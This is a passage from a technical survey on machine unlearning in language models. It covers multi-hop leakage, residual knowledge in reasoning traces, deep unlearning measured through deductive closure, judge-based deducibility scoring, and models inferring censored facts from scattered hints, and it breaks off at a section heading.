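The layer hypothesis assumes that a model can join facts in a single pass, but even intact models do this unreliably. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three families of large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with their written reasoning switched off. When the models had to recall Wikidata facts they were known to have, they correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops, so their main difficulty was joining facts from memory.

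Smaller models can struggle to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Each test prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a birth year that required using one of those statements. The best models answered about 50% correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage.

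According to earlier research summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the likely cause is that models often identify the bridge entity correctly, but their higher layers then fail to use it.

These results make it hard to attribute Shah and colleagues' pattern to silent reasoning, because models get worse at chaining facts with every added hop, whereas leakage after unlearning rose with every hop. Shah and colleagues chose questions that the original model could mostly answer, which explains the high initial accuracy but not why the longest questions kept working best after unlearning. The extra clues in longer questions are a more natural explanation.

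The result on TOFU's invented authors is more puzzling. Shah and colleagues' original model answered 86.3% of two-hop and 78.6% of three-hop questions about them, but *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models cannot combine separately learned invented facts without writing out the steps. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, until they recalled every single fact perfectly, yet without written steps the models did no better than chance on unseen two-hop questions. Shah and colleagues' model may have written down some steps without being asked, or the questions may have needed less reasoning than their number of hops suggests. Either way, a question's number of hops doesn't reliably show how many steps a model took to answer it.

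### When the model writes out its reasoning

The same four models did well on two-hop questions once they could write out their steps. After a model writes down the bridge entity, it can use all its layers to look up the next fact, so it no longer needs a second copy of that fact in the later layers.

Written reasoning can't explain the first findings of leakage. Choi and colleagues measured probing accuracy by which answer the model ranked first, so the models wrote no reasoning before answering. In Shah and colleagues' test, asking for written steps made almost no difference, and one of those steps requires answering a direct question that unlearning should block.

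Reasoning models may escape this difficulty. They write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer, and training only on final answers does little to change the trace. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) applied RMU to a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Unlearning lowered the accuracy of the model's final answers on WMDP and made it worse at mathematics and science problems, but sensitive content remained in its traces.

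*R-TOFU* (2025) compared several choices of which text to train on when making a reasoning model forget facts. Training against the final answer, or replacing it with "I don't know", stopped the model from stating the fact but left parts of it in the reasoning, which the training had not targeted, so this is another case of suppression. For the smallest forget set, training only against the reasoning worked best for both the reasoning and the final answers. This suggests that the model depended on its written steps to reach the answer.

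Average leakage scores don't show how often the reasoning trace retains forgotten content when the final answer is wrong or leaves it out. *CiPO* (2026), for example, uses a language model to mark each final answer right or wrong and, separately, to rate from 0 to 1 how much of the forgotten knowledge the trace retains or hints at. A tester has to compare the two scores reply by reply to count the cases where the trace leaks but the answer doesn't.

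ShadowBench allows at least a lower limit. Let $L$ be the share of traces that contain the forgotten name and $A$ the share of correct final choices. Even if every correct choice came with the name, the share of wrong choices that also came with it must be at least

$$\frac{L-A}{1-A}$$

After NPO, Qwen3-8B named the person in 92.2% of its traces and chose the correct option 64.9% of the time. The name therefore appeared in at least $(0.922-0.649)/0.351$, or about 78%, of the traces that led to a wrong choice. After gradient ascent, the corresponding minimum was about 84%. The options never name the person, so a tester who looked only at the final choices would miss the name in all of these traces.

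The figures come from unlearning one person, Elon Musk. In one trace, the unlearned model used his name to get from the Hyperloop, a transport concept, to his company Neuralink. When Maharjan and Liu repeated the NPO experiment with other entities, the entity's name appeared in over 74% of traces for well-known entities but in none for obscure ones. The model still chose the correct answer in 60 to 90% of cases about the obscure entities. It could apparently connect two facts about a person without writing the name, so the name's absence from a trace is weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

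To test whether the name helps, Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that Qwen had answered correctly and told it not to mention the name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. This suggests that the name is useful but often unnecessary, although the instruction may also have disturbed the reasoning in other ways. They do not make clear whether the model was the original Qwen or an unlearned one, so the test provides little evidence about what remains after unlearning.

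More recent work has begun to apply unlearning to reasoning traces as well as final answers. *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning for reasoning models as removing the forget set's influence from both.

### How the fact was first learned

How hard a fact is to remove also depends on the text the model learned it from. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, 2025) taught three models the same invented facts in different ways, then unlearned some of them with gradient ascent or task vectors. One of their two datasets extends the invented families from Wu and colleagues' 2024 study of deep unlearning, with 862 facts about 100 people. The other extends TOFU.

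The researchers gradually strengthened the unlearning and tracked how fast the model lost the target facts and the facts it should keep. Their main score is the area under the resulting curve, adjusted for the model's initial knowledge. A score of 0.5 means the model loses both kinds of fact at the same rate, and a higher score means it loses the target facts faster. They tested knowledge with wordings that appeared in neither training nor unlearning.

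Facts learned from three paraphrases were easier to remove than facts learned from one sentence. Unlearning worked as well or better on the paraphrased version in 44 of 48 reported comparisons, though the difference was usually only a few hundredths. This happened even though paraphrases also teach a fact more thoroughly. Llama-2-7B gave the right answer to unseen wordings an average probability of 0.68 after learning from paraphrases, versus 0.47 after single sentences. Perhaps several wordings lead the model to store the fact in one shared form, which unlearning can then reach from any of them.

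Varying the wording during unlearning also helped. When Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri unlearned each fact with several new wordings instead of one, the score rose in 13 of 16 comparisons, by up to 0.10. We would expect this if unlearning tends to suppress a fact only in wordings close to those it uses.

Facts learned from longer passages were much harder to remove selectively. When each passage described a whole person and only some of its facts were targets, scores on the family dataset were between 0.45 and 0.61, so the model often lost the facts it was meant to keep about as fast as the targets. Unlearning everything about a person raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.13. Writing each passage as separate sentences, one per fact, raised them by 0.09 to 0.14, even though the targets still shared a passage with the facts to keep.

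The study included no chained questions, but its results suggest one reason chains about famous people survive. If a model learns about *The Shining*, King and Torrance from the same sentences, a developer may struggle to remove the link to King without damaging the other links. Retain training that protects those other links may also help preserve the link to King.

But famous facts also appear in many wordings, which should make them easier to remove, according to the study's other result. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri tested only facts that models had learned in fine-tuning, so they can't say which effect is stronger for facts from a model's original training. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from the original training.

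## How can an erased fact be deduced from the facts that were kept?

Someone can deduce an erased fact by applying a general rule to supporting facts that the model still gives. Wu and colleagues defined this risk formally and tested four unlearning methods against it. Even when removing only 80% of the facts needed to block a deduction, each method also removed, on average, more than a fifth of the other facts the model had learned.

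In one example, the fact to be erased is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, and the supporting facts are that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father.

### Rules and deductive closure

A logical rule says that whenever certain facts hold, another fact holds as well. The rule in the example is

$$(A, \text{husband}, C) \wedge (B, \text{father}, C) \rightarrow (A, \text{child}, B)$$

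where $A$, $B$ and $C$ stand for any people and $\wedge$ means "and". Putting in Camila, Wyatt and Xavier gives the target.

Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the set of facts the model knows and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{R})$ contains the facts in $\mathcal{K}$ and everything that follows from them by the rules, in any number of steps. A program can compute it by applying every rule wherever it fits, adding the conclusions to the set, and repeating until nothing new appears. It has to repeat because a rule may need a conclusion that another rule produced. For example, if $\mathcal{K}$ records a marriage only as "Xavier's wife is Camila", one rule gives "Camila's husband is Xavier", and the rule above can then use that fact.

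Now let $U$ be all the facts the model has lost through unlearning, whether the developer meant to remove them or not. The model has deeply unlearned the target $k$ if

$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U, \mathcal{R})$$

which means that the target does not follow from the facts that are left. If the model has lost $k$ but $k$ still follows from the rest, the unlearning is superficial.

Deep unlearning is defined relative to a chosen set of rules $\mathcal{R}$, so a target that cannot be deduced under one set may become deducible if someone thinks of another rule.

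### Several ways to block one deduction

A set of facts $U^*$ is a minimal deep unlearning set if the fact $k$ can't be deduced once the set is removed, i.e. $k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U^*, \mathcal{R})$, and putting back any one of its facts makes $k$ deducible again.

There can be several such sets, even in a very small family. Suppose the model knows these four facts:

1. (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross)
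2. (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross)
3. (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross)
4. (Xavier Ross, wife, Camila Flores)

Fact 1 is the target. Facts 2 and 3 together imply it, and so do facts 3 and 4. Facts 2 and 4 imply each other because they describe the same marriage.

Removing facts 1 and 3 is enough, because without the fact about Wyatt's father nothing connects Wyatt with Camila. Alternatively, we can keep the fact about his father and remove the marriage, which requires removing both facts 2 and 4 because each can be deduced from the other. The minimal sets are therefore $\{1, 3\}$ and $\{1, 2, 4\}$. Both are minimal despite their different sizes, because neither contains a fact that could safely stay.

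Wu and colleagues need a collection of these sets to score a method fairly. A method that removes the marriage has solved the problem as well as one that removes the father, and it shouldn't lose points for the choice. (A developer who wants to remove as little as possible has a different problem, which some removal methods treat as finding a minimum cut through the network of facts.)

Their algorithm starts with a list of facts to erase that contains only the target. It looks for every combination of facts that implies the target and puts at least one fact from each combination on the list. Because a listed fact may itself follow from other facts, the algorithm repeats this step for each new entry. It stops when every combination that implies a listed fact includes at least one fact on the list.

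In the Flores family, the algorithm might choose fact 2 from the combination of 2 and 3, and fact 3 from the combination of 3 and 4. Fact 4 implies fact 2, so the algorithm then has to add fact 4 as well. All four facts are now on the list, which is more than necessary.

In the last stage, pruning, the algorithm puts removed facts back one at a time, keeping each one if the target still can't be deduced. If it tries facts 2 and 4 before fact 3, both can return because the fact about Wyatt's father is still missing, which leaves $\{1, 3\}$ removed. If it tries fact 3 first, that fact can return because the fact about the marriage is missing, which leaves $\{1, 2, 4\}$ removed. Different choices lead to different minimal sets, so repeated runs build up a collection of them.

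The search has to cover the whole closure, including facts the model never learned directly, or it could miss a route that passes through an intermediate conclusion. Before pruning, the algorithm drops these derived facts from the list, because a developer can only remove what the model holds.

Wu and colleagues prove that every set found this way blocks the deduction. For each rule whose conclusion is on the list, the algorithm also lists at least one of the rule's conditions, so no listed fact can follow from the unlisted ones. This includes the target, which is on the list from the start. The pruning stage then ensures that the set is minimal.

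The proof does not guarantee that the algorithm finds every minimal set. In the family data described below, it found 6 to 17 different sets for more than half of the facts. Wu and colleagues consider this enough for a good approximation.

### Recall and accuracy

Recall measures how much of a minimal set the method has removed. Because any minimal set will do, the score uses the one that the method came closest to completing:

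$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy measures what happened to the facts outside that set, all of which could have stayed:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{|(\mathcal{K} \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|\mathcal{K} \setminus U^*|}$$

Suppose a model knows 10 facts and the closest minimal set contains 3 of them. If a method removes 2 of these 3 facts and 1 other, its recall is 2/3. It keeps 6 of the 7 facts that could have stayed, so its accuracy is 6/7.

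The target remains deducible in this example, as it does whenever recall is below 1. If the lost facts $U$ blocked every deduction of the target, we could put back each fact that isn't needed to block them, as described above, and be left with a minimal set inside $U$. The method would have removed all of that set, so its recall would be 1. A method with a recall of 0.9 is therefore close to blocking the deduction, but somebody with the right rules can still make it.

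This argument assumes that the tester knows all the minimal sets. The algorithm may miss some, so a method could succeed by completing a set that isn't in the collection and still have a recall below 1. The approximation can make recall too low but never too high. A tester can avoid the problem by computing the closure of the remaining facts and checking whether it contains the target.

Recall also gives some credit for superficial unlearning. If the model originally knew the target, every minimal set contains it, so a method that removes only the target still scores $1/|U^*|$. This score is 1/2 for the set $\{1, 3\}$ in the Flores family. According to Wu and colleagues, deep unlearning of one fact in their data can require removing more than 10 facts, and for a set of 11 the score would be only about 9%.

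Accuracy is also harder to interpret because some facts outside the chosen set may support the target. For example, if a method removes all four facts about the Flores family, its recall is 1 because it removed facts 1 and 3, and losing the fact about the marriage counts as damage. A low accuracy can therefore partly reflect the loss of facts that were closely related to the target but didn't need to be removed.

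### A family history for 100 invented people

Real models are hard to test this way because nobody has a full list of what they know. Wu and colleagues therefore created a knowledge base about 100 invented people and taught it to their models. The dataset, called EDU-RELAT in the earlier version of the paper, has 400 facts about family relationships, 300 biographical facts (each person's birth year, birthplace and job) and 48 rules. The family facts cover 11 relationships, most commonly child, father and mother.

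The details follow some realistic patterns. Children normally have their father's surname, and a woman occasionally takes her husband's. A child's birth year depends on the mother's, and most children are born in the same US state as a parent. GPT-4 generated lists of typical jobs for each decade from 1900 to 2020, so the dataset includes television repairmen and stenographers as well as software engineers.

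The models were GPT2-XL from OpenAI (1.5 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 from Microsoft (1.3 billion), and Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B from Meta. Each learned the facts as questions and answers until it had memorised all of them, so if a model fails a question about the family after unlearning, it has lost something it could state before.

Three of the four unlearning methods were gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors. The fourth, Who's Harry Potter, has the name of the books that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made a model forget in 2023. Like task vectors, it uses a copy of the model that has overfitted to the target. But it works on the probabilities of the next word instead of on the weights:

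$$P_{original} - \alpha \max(P_{overfit} - P_{original},\, 0)$$

If the overfitted copy gives a word a higher probability than the original does, the method lowers that word's probability, and $\alpha$ determines by how much. It does not adjust any other words.

Wu and colleagues chose five target facts for each relationship, 55 in total, and unlearned them one at a time. For each target they tried several strengths of unlearning, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps of gradient ascent. They recorded the accuracy once recall reached at least 0.8, and the recall they could reach while keeping accuracy at 0.8 or above. Choosing the strength separately for each target favors the methods, because a developer could do this only by computing recall, which requires the rules and the full list of facts.

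The methods did not use any retain data (examples of knowledge the model should keep). A developer would have to choose such data carefully for deep unlearning, because training on supporting facts such as Camila's marriage will strengthen the knowledge that makes the target deducible.

### What it cost to remove one fact

When only the target had to be removed, gradient ascent made the models forget it without a significant loss of accuracy on the other facts. Deep unlearning reduced that accuracy much more. The table gives results from the earlier version of the paper, showing the average accuracy on the other facts when recall was at least 0.8.

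| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Even in the best result, from gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, erasing one fact also erased 23% of the facts that could have been kept, or roughly 160 of the 700 in the dataset.

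When the methods had to keep accuracy at 0.8 or above, they missed supporting facts instead. On Llama-2-7B, recall was 0.75 for gradient ascent, 0.70 for NPO and 0.58 for task vectors. On Llama-3-8B, it was 0.73, 0.44 and 0.48. No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any of the models. Even reaching both would have been a modest achievement, since an accuracy of 0.8 is a large loss for removing a single fact, and a recall of 0.8 usually leaves the target deducible.

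The figures for Who's Harry Potter are probably very low because the method seldom reached a recall of 0.8, rather than because it destroyed nearly everything else. Its recall stopped rising at a low level even when Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 100 million. The method can only push down words that are more likely in the overfitted copy, and there is no particular reason why overfitting to the name of Camila's child would make her husband's name more likely. Increasing $\alpha$ therefore doesn't erase more facts.

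For the other methods, the losses were largest among facts similar to the target. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two Llama models, accuracy was above 0.8 for biographical facts but only 0.6 for family relationships, the category that included all the targets. Wu and colleagues suggest that unlearning affects other family facts more easily because they are closer to the target.

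This raises the question of whether the methods found the supporting facts or simply damaged the model's knowledge of families in general. The Flores family gives a rough idea of how far chance alone could go. Suppose a method removes the target and the model also loses each of the other three facts with a probability of 40%, independently and regardless of their role. The expected recall is then

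$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times \left(0.36 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.48 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.16 \times 1\right) \approx 0.80$$

The 0.4 is the chance that the model loses the fact about Wyatt's father, which completes the set $\{1, 3\}$. The terms in brackets cover the cases where that fact survives and the model loses neither, one or both of the facts about the marriage. So a loss of 40% of the family facts, which is about what gradient ascent caused, can produce a recall of 0.8 even if the facts are lost at random. In about half of these cases, the target would still be deducible.

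Chance raises recall less when the sets are bigger. With a single set of 11 facts, the same losses would give a recall of only about 0.45, although having several possible sets would raise this somewhat. The methods may therefore have found some supporting facts selectively, but the averages overstate their success. A comparison with random removal of family facts would show by how much.

### Did larger models do better?

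Wu and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors worked better on the two Llama models than on the two smaller ones. They suspect that a larger model captures the relations between facts better, so removing one fact also affects the facts that imply it.

The accuracy figures in the table support the first part, since both Llama models did better than both smaller models with each of these three methods. The recall figures are less clear. With task vectors, recall at an accuracy of at least 0.8 was 0.61 for GPT2-XL and 0.49 for Phi-1.5, nearly the same as the 0.58 and 0.48 for the Llama models. Llama-3-8B also had lower recall than the slightly smaller Llama-2-7B with all three methods.

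The four models differ in many ways besides size, including training data and age, and even the largest is small by 2026 standards. The results therefore don't show whether deep unlearning would be easier in a current frontier model. The proposed explanation would need a separate test, such as checking whether models that better understand family relationships also lose supporting facts more selectively.

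### The revised paper

All the scores above come from the earlier version, which used EDU-RELAT. By its fourth version, the paper had a dataset called Eval-DU, which also describes invented families and involves multi-step deductions. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri count 862 facts in it, compared with 700 in EDU-RELAT. If each person still has three biographical facts, family facts have increased from 400 to 562. More family facts can mean more ways to deduce a target, so recall on the two datasets is not directly comparable.

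The fourth version also includes a test of single-step deductions drawn from MQuAKE, the dataset of real facts that Choi and colleagues used for chained questions. This addresses a weakness of the earlier version, which tested only facts about invented people that the models had learned in fine-tuning.

Another addition is Success-DU, which is used alongside recall and accuracy and measures whether deep unlearning succeeded. It is useful because average recall can be high even when unlearning often fails. If a method removes 9 of the 10 facts in a minimal set for every target, its recall is 0.9, yet every target is still deducible.

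The conclusion stayed the same after these changes. The fourth version finds that current methods either fail to unlearn deeply or remove too many unrelated facts, and suggests that deep unlearning may need algorithms designed for it. Wu and colleagues had already suggested in the earlier version that such algorithms could use the connections between facts. They distinguish a white-box setting, where the developer knows all the rules and facts, from a black-box setting, where the developer does not. Only the black-box setting is realistic for a model trained on web text.

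### A deduction needs somebody to make it

The most important limit of this approach is that a program outside the model applies the rules. The program queries the model for individual facts, computes what follows from them, and counts the erased fact as deducible if it is among the results, even though the model itself may never make that deduction.

In the experiments with superficial unlearning, models trained with gradient ascent failed the question about the target even though they had kept nearly all the other facts, so they were evidently not deducing the answer when asked. This is weak evidence about their ability to reason, because unlearning had trained them not to give that answer. But it agrees with the finding in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that models could not combine separately learned invented facts without writing out the steps. A reasoning model does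 write out steps, so it might make the deduction unprompted, but Wu and colleagues didn't test one.

Recall is therefore best read as a measure of what a determined user could work out, and even that user may find the deduction harder than the logic suggests. Somebody who wants to know the name of Camila's child can ask the model who her husband is and learn that he is Xavier Ross. But the next fact is stored as the answer to "Who is Wyatt's father?", which the user can't ask without already knowing Wyatt's name. If Xavier is Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Xavier's child, but a language model that learned the fact in one direction often can't give it in the other. The user will get further if the model can also name Xavier's children, or if the user already suspects that Wyatt is Camila's son and only wants confirmation.

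In other respects, the rules make deduction look harder than it is. They cover only strict logical steps, but a user can also guess from what is likely. In EDU-RELAT, somebody who knows the surname pattern can guess that Wyatt Ross's father is one of the men called Ross. A parent's birthplace is a good guess for the child's. So a method could have a recall of 1 and still leave the user with a short list of candidates. The closure also treats every fact as either known or unknown, whereas *Do LLMs Really Forget?* attaches a confidence score to each fact and uses a language model to judge what follows from them.

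How the model learned the facts also matters. EDU-RELAT teaches each fact through its own question and answer, but a real biography often gives a person's spouse, parents and children within a few sentences. The extended dataset from Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri includes such passages. One names Richard Perry's wife and then his four children, so a model learns a fact and its supporting facts from the same text. When unlearning the targets also removes other facts from such a passage, the researchers count every loss as damage. For deep unlearning, some of these losses would be desirable, because the supporting facts have to be removed too.

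Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri found that unlearning was more selective when the facts to keep had appeared in several paraphrases during training and the targets in only one wording. If the facts that imply a target are among those to keep, the same conditions should help them survive. When many pages describe a person's marriage and family, a private detail about that person that appears only once on the web may therefore be easy to remove, but it may be hard to stop the model from deducing it. The researchers did not measure whether the removed facts remained deducible, so this is a conjecture.

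## How is deducibility measured when a model's knowledge is uncertain?

Testers can record how confident an unlearned model is in each related fact, then have a second language model judge whether those facts together support the erased one. Wei, Niu and colleagues introduced this approach in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (NeurIPS 2025), which is a different paper from the 2026 study with the same main title that trains decoders on each layer. In all 40 of the 2025 paper's comparisons, unlearning looked less effective by this measure than when only the erased fact was checked.

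### What fixed rules leave out

Wu and colleagues' test of deep unlearning uses rules that always hold and facts that the model either has or lacks, but much real inference is only probable. A model that no longer states that someone is a company's chief executive may still describe that person overseeing operations, attending board meetings and signing executive decisions. None of these facts proves that the person is the chief executive, but together they make it likely. Similarly, a footballer usually lives near his club, and a student near her university.

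Models also know some facts better than others. To record this, Wei and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the rule-based study, add a fourth element to each triple, a score $u$ for the model's confidence. Let $G$ be the graph of everything the unlearned model holds, $e$ the target fact, and $f(G,e)$ a judge's rating of how strongly $G$ supports $e$. The model has unlearned the target to level $\gamma$ if

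$$f(G,e) \leq \gamma$$

Whether a target can be deduced is now a matter of degree, and the answer depends on how capable the judge is.

### Collecting facts and confidence

The tester first needs a source of candidate facts. Wei and colleagues used YAGO3-10, a public knowledge graph with over a million triples and 37 types of relation. They took every entity within three steps of the target's subject in the graph and asked the model whether each possible relation held, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options. They had also tried having the model choose all suitable relations from a list, but it often picked false ones.

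The confidence score is the entropy of the three answers:

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.58 when all three answers are equally likely. A fact enters the graph if "Yes" is the most likely answer and the entropy is no higher than a threshold $u^*$, which is 1 by default. At an entropy of exactly 1, the probability of "Yes" can be from 50% to 77%, so the default threshold lets in facts the model is quite uncertain about.

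These probabilities mean little unless they match how often the model is right. For the Llama model in the study, confidence and accuracy initially differed by 0.475 on average. Rescaling the model's output with a single constant reduced the gap to 0.031. But a constant that works for the original model may not work after unlearning.

The search then repeats from each accepted entity. When it ends, the tester keeps only paths that lead from the target's subject to its object in at most three facts.

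### Two uncertain paths to one fact

The judge is o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It receives the graph, the entropies and the target, with instructions to treat the graph as true and use no other knowledge. It gives a score from 0 (no logical path) to 5 (very strong support), and 3 or more means the target can reasonably be inferred.

Measured deducibility can depend heavily on the threshold. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn that the invented novelist Mira Tolland lives in Harrow Bay. The model no longer confirms this, but it still answers "Yes" when asked about four related facts, with all the remaining probability on "Unknown".

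| Path | Fact | Probability of "Yes" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | (Mira Tolland, works at, Saltmarsh College) | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Work | (Saltmarsh College, located in, Harrow Bay) | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Marriage | (Mira Tolland, spouse, Jon Pell) | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Marriage | (Jon Pell, lives in, Harrow Bay) | 0.80 | 0.72 |

With the threshold at 1, the graph contains both paths. The judge's instructions give a score of 3 for one to three uncertain paths, so the target counts as inferable. At 0.65, the fact about Jon Pell's home drops out, but the path through the college remains, so the score should stay at 3. At 0.5, each path loses a link, leaving the graph empty. The score is then 0 and the target counts as forgotten, although the model has not changed.

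The strict threshold throws away good evidence. Suppose that lecturers live in the town where they work 80% of the time, and that married people live in the same town 90% of the time. The path through the college then holds with a probability of $0.85 \times 0.95 \times 0.8$, and the path through the marriage with $0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.9$, or about 65% each. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one holds is

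$$1-(1-0.65)^2 \approx 0.88$$

The 88% figure is probably too high because real paths are rarely independent, and both may come from the same web page. Still, two facts that a tester might dismiss as uncertain can together leave little doubt about a third. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, stricter thresholds likewise made unlearning look more effective.

### How well the judge agreed with people

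To check the judge, Wei and colleagues took 50 targets that the models knew and randomly hid parts of their graphs to vary the strength of the evidence. Three doctoral students rated the graphs under the same instructions as the judge. The judge rated each graph three times, and its average ratings correlated strongly with the students' average ratings. The researchers also read the judge's reasoning on 50 graphs and found no use of outside knowledge.

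Human error caused some of the disagreements. One student gave a score of 0 to a graph of 47 facts that included the target itself. People struggled most with graphs of 50 to 100 facts, so human scores are an imperfect standard for this task.

Another disagreement points to a problem with the graphs. The target was that Mooresville, North Carolina, is in Iredell County. The judge gave it 1, but the human rating was 4, based on a path from Mooresville to Mecklenburg County, from there to Pineville, and from Pineville to Iredell County. Pineville is actually a town in Mecklenburg County, so the model had the second step backwards. The path is logically valid only under the instruction to accept every fact in the graph.

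Such a path would also help a real user less than its rating suggests. The tester knows the answer and discards every path that ends elsewhere, but a user who doesn't know it might find equally good paths to several other counties. Rating paths to false targets in the same way would show how much of the support is specific to the true target.

### Direct scores and judged scores

Wei and colleagues had Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each unlearn 200 facts. They tested gradient ascent, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, NPO, training on random words in place of the right answer, and SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and towards them on the retain set. For each method, they updated either all the weights or only those added by LoRA, and trained on either plain sentences or yes-or-no questions like those in the test.

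Effectiveness is the average proportion by which unlearning lowers the judge's score:

$$\text{UES} = \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\frac{f(G_e,e)-f(G_e^{unl},e)}{f(G_e,e)}\right]$$

Here $G_e$ is the graph around the target before unlearning and $G_e^{unl}$ is the graph afterwards. If Mira Tolland's home scored 5 before unlearning and 3 afterwards, effectiveness would be 0.4. In the direct version, the judge receives only the target and the model's confidence in it.

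The table shows the five settings in which direct effectiveness was at least 0.3 and at least 80% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. The fourth column gives the share of facts in the original supporting graph that survived.

| Model and method | Direct | With related facts | Supporting facts kept | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent with retain training, all weights, sentences | 0.702 | 0.534 | 49% | 85% |
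| Llama, NPO, LoRA, questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 6% | 94% |
| Qwen, gradient ascent, LoRA, questions | 0.474 | 0.289 | 63% | 93% |
| Llama, gradient ascent with retain training, LoRA, questions | 0.433 | 0.324 | 66% | 99% |
| Qwen, NPO, LoRA, sentences | 0.389 | 0.244 | 65% | 94% |

The two scores differ by 0.11 to 0.19 in these settings. Wei and colleagues emphasise relative drops, which exceeded 30% in more than half of all settings, but many of these drops come from methods that had hardly removed anything. The direct score was below 0.2 in 23 of the 40 settings. For example, Llama's direct score for NPO with LoRA and sentences was only 0.181, and it fell by 94% to 0.010 once the judge had the related facts.

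The judge with the full graph has all the evidence that the direct version has, plus more, so it will rarely find the target harder to infer. Because the comparison also has this difference built in, the informative part is how large the difference is.

Not all of the extra evidence comes from deduction, either. One model, either Llama or Qwen, appeared to forget that Alexander Morten played for the football club Wanderers, as the entropy rose from 0.437 to 1.328. But the model still confirmed that he "worked at" Wanderers, with an entropy of 0.644. That is nearly the same fact, so it is better evidence of residual knowledge than of inference. By contrast, Oxford Properties' ownership of Brookfield Place in Toronto could be deduced from two separate beliefs, that Oxford owns a company called Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns the building.

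Llama kept only 6% of the supporting facts with NPO and questions. This result looks like the best compromise in the table, with a judged score of 0.585 and 94% of neighbouring answers unchanged, but the measure of neighbouring answers leaves out the supporting facts. Wu and colleagues' accuracy measure would count many of these losses as damage.

The highest scores came from damaged models. When Llama unlearned from questions using gradient ascent with retain training and updates to all weights, effectiveness was 0.956 when tested directly and 0.904 when tested with related facts, but only 17.5% of neighbouring answers stayed the same. Models that kept so few neighbouring answers sometimes stopped answering "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". The test drops a fact whenever "Yes" is not the most likely reply, so a model that can no longer follow the format appears to have forgotten the fact.

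### Models that infer facts from scattered hints

In the tests described so far, a tester collects the facts and a separate model draws the conclusion. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Connecting the Dots* that a model can do both itself during training. They wanted to know whether a model could still learn a dangerous fact that had been censored from its training data if hints remained in many different documents.

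In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-3.5 on noisy distances between known cities and "City 50337", which stood for Paris. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away. The training data covered five such disguised cities, with 5,045 examples each, and never named any of them. Without examples in the prompt or written reasoning, the models could then say which city a number stood for 56% of the time on average. Under the same conditions, they also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

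GPT-3.5 did much worse when it was given up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them, so Treutlein and colleagues think the models identify the city during training rather than by recalling the distances when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models.

Even a retrained baseline might therefore answer the direct question about a fact it never saw stated. But the experiment used thousands of examples designed to point to one answer, a city the model already knew well, unlike the name of a private person's mother. Results were also unreliable on harder tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to show this ability where it would matter for safety.

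In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) later found that in many out-of-context reasoning experiments, LoRA training in effect adds one constant vector to the model's activations, which steers it towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly produced the same kind of generalisation. This suggests that the model may not need to work through the hints step by step.

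The conclusions a model draws can also be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested five language models and traced both correct inferences and invented facts to the same tendency to associate concepts, whether or not they are related. Someone who asks a model for an erased fact may therefore get a confident guess with no sign of whether the hints justified it.

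Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as any non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the model's context, whether it happens in training or while the model computes its answer. The timing could matter to a developer. A conclusion drawn in training is stored in the weights, where unlearning can target it like any other fact, but one that the model draws anew for each question will return for as long as the hints that support it remain.

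### Facts that the model was also meant to keep

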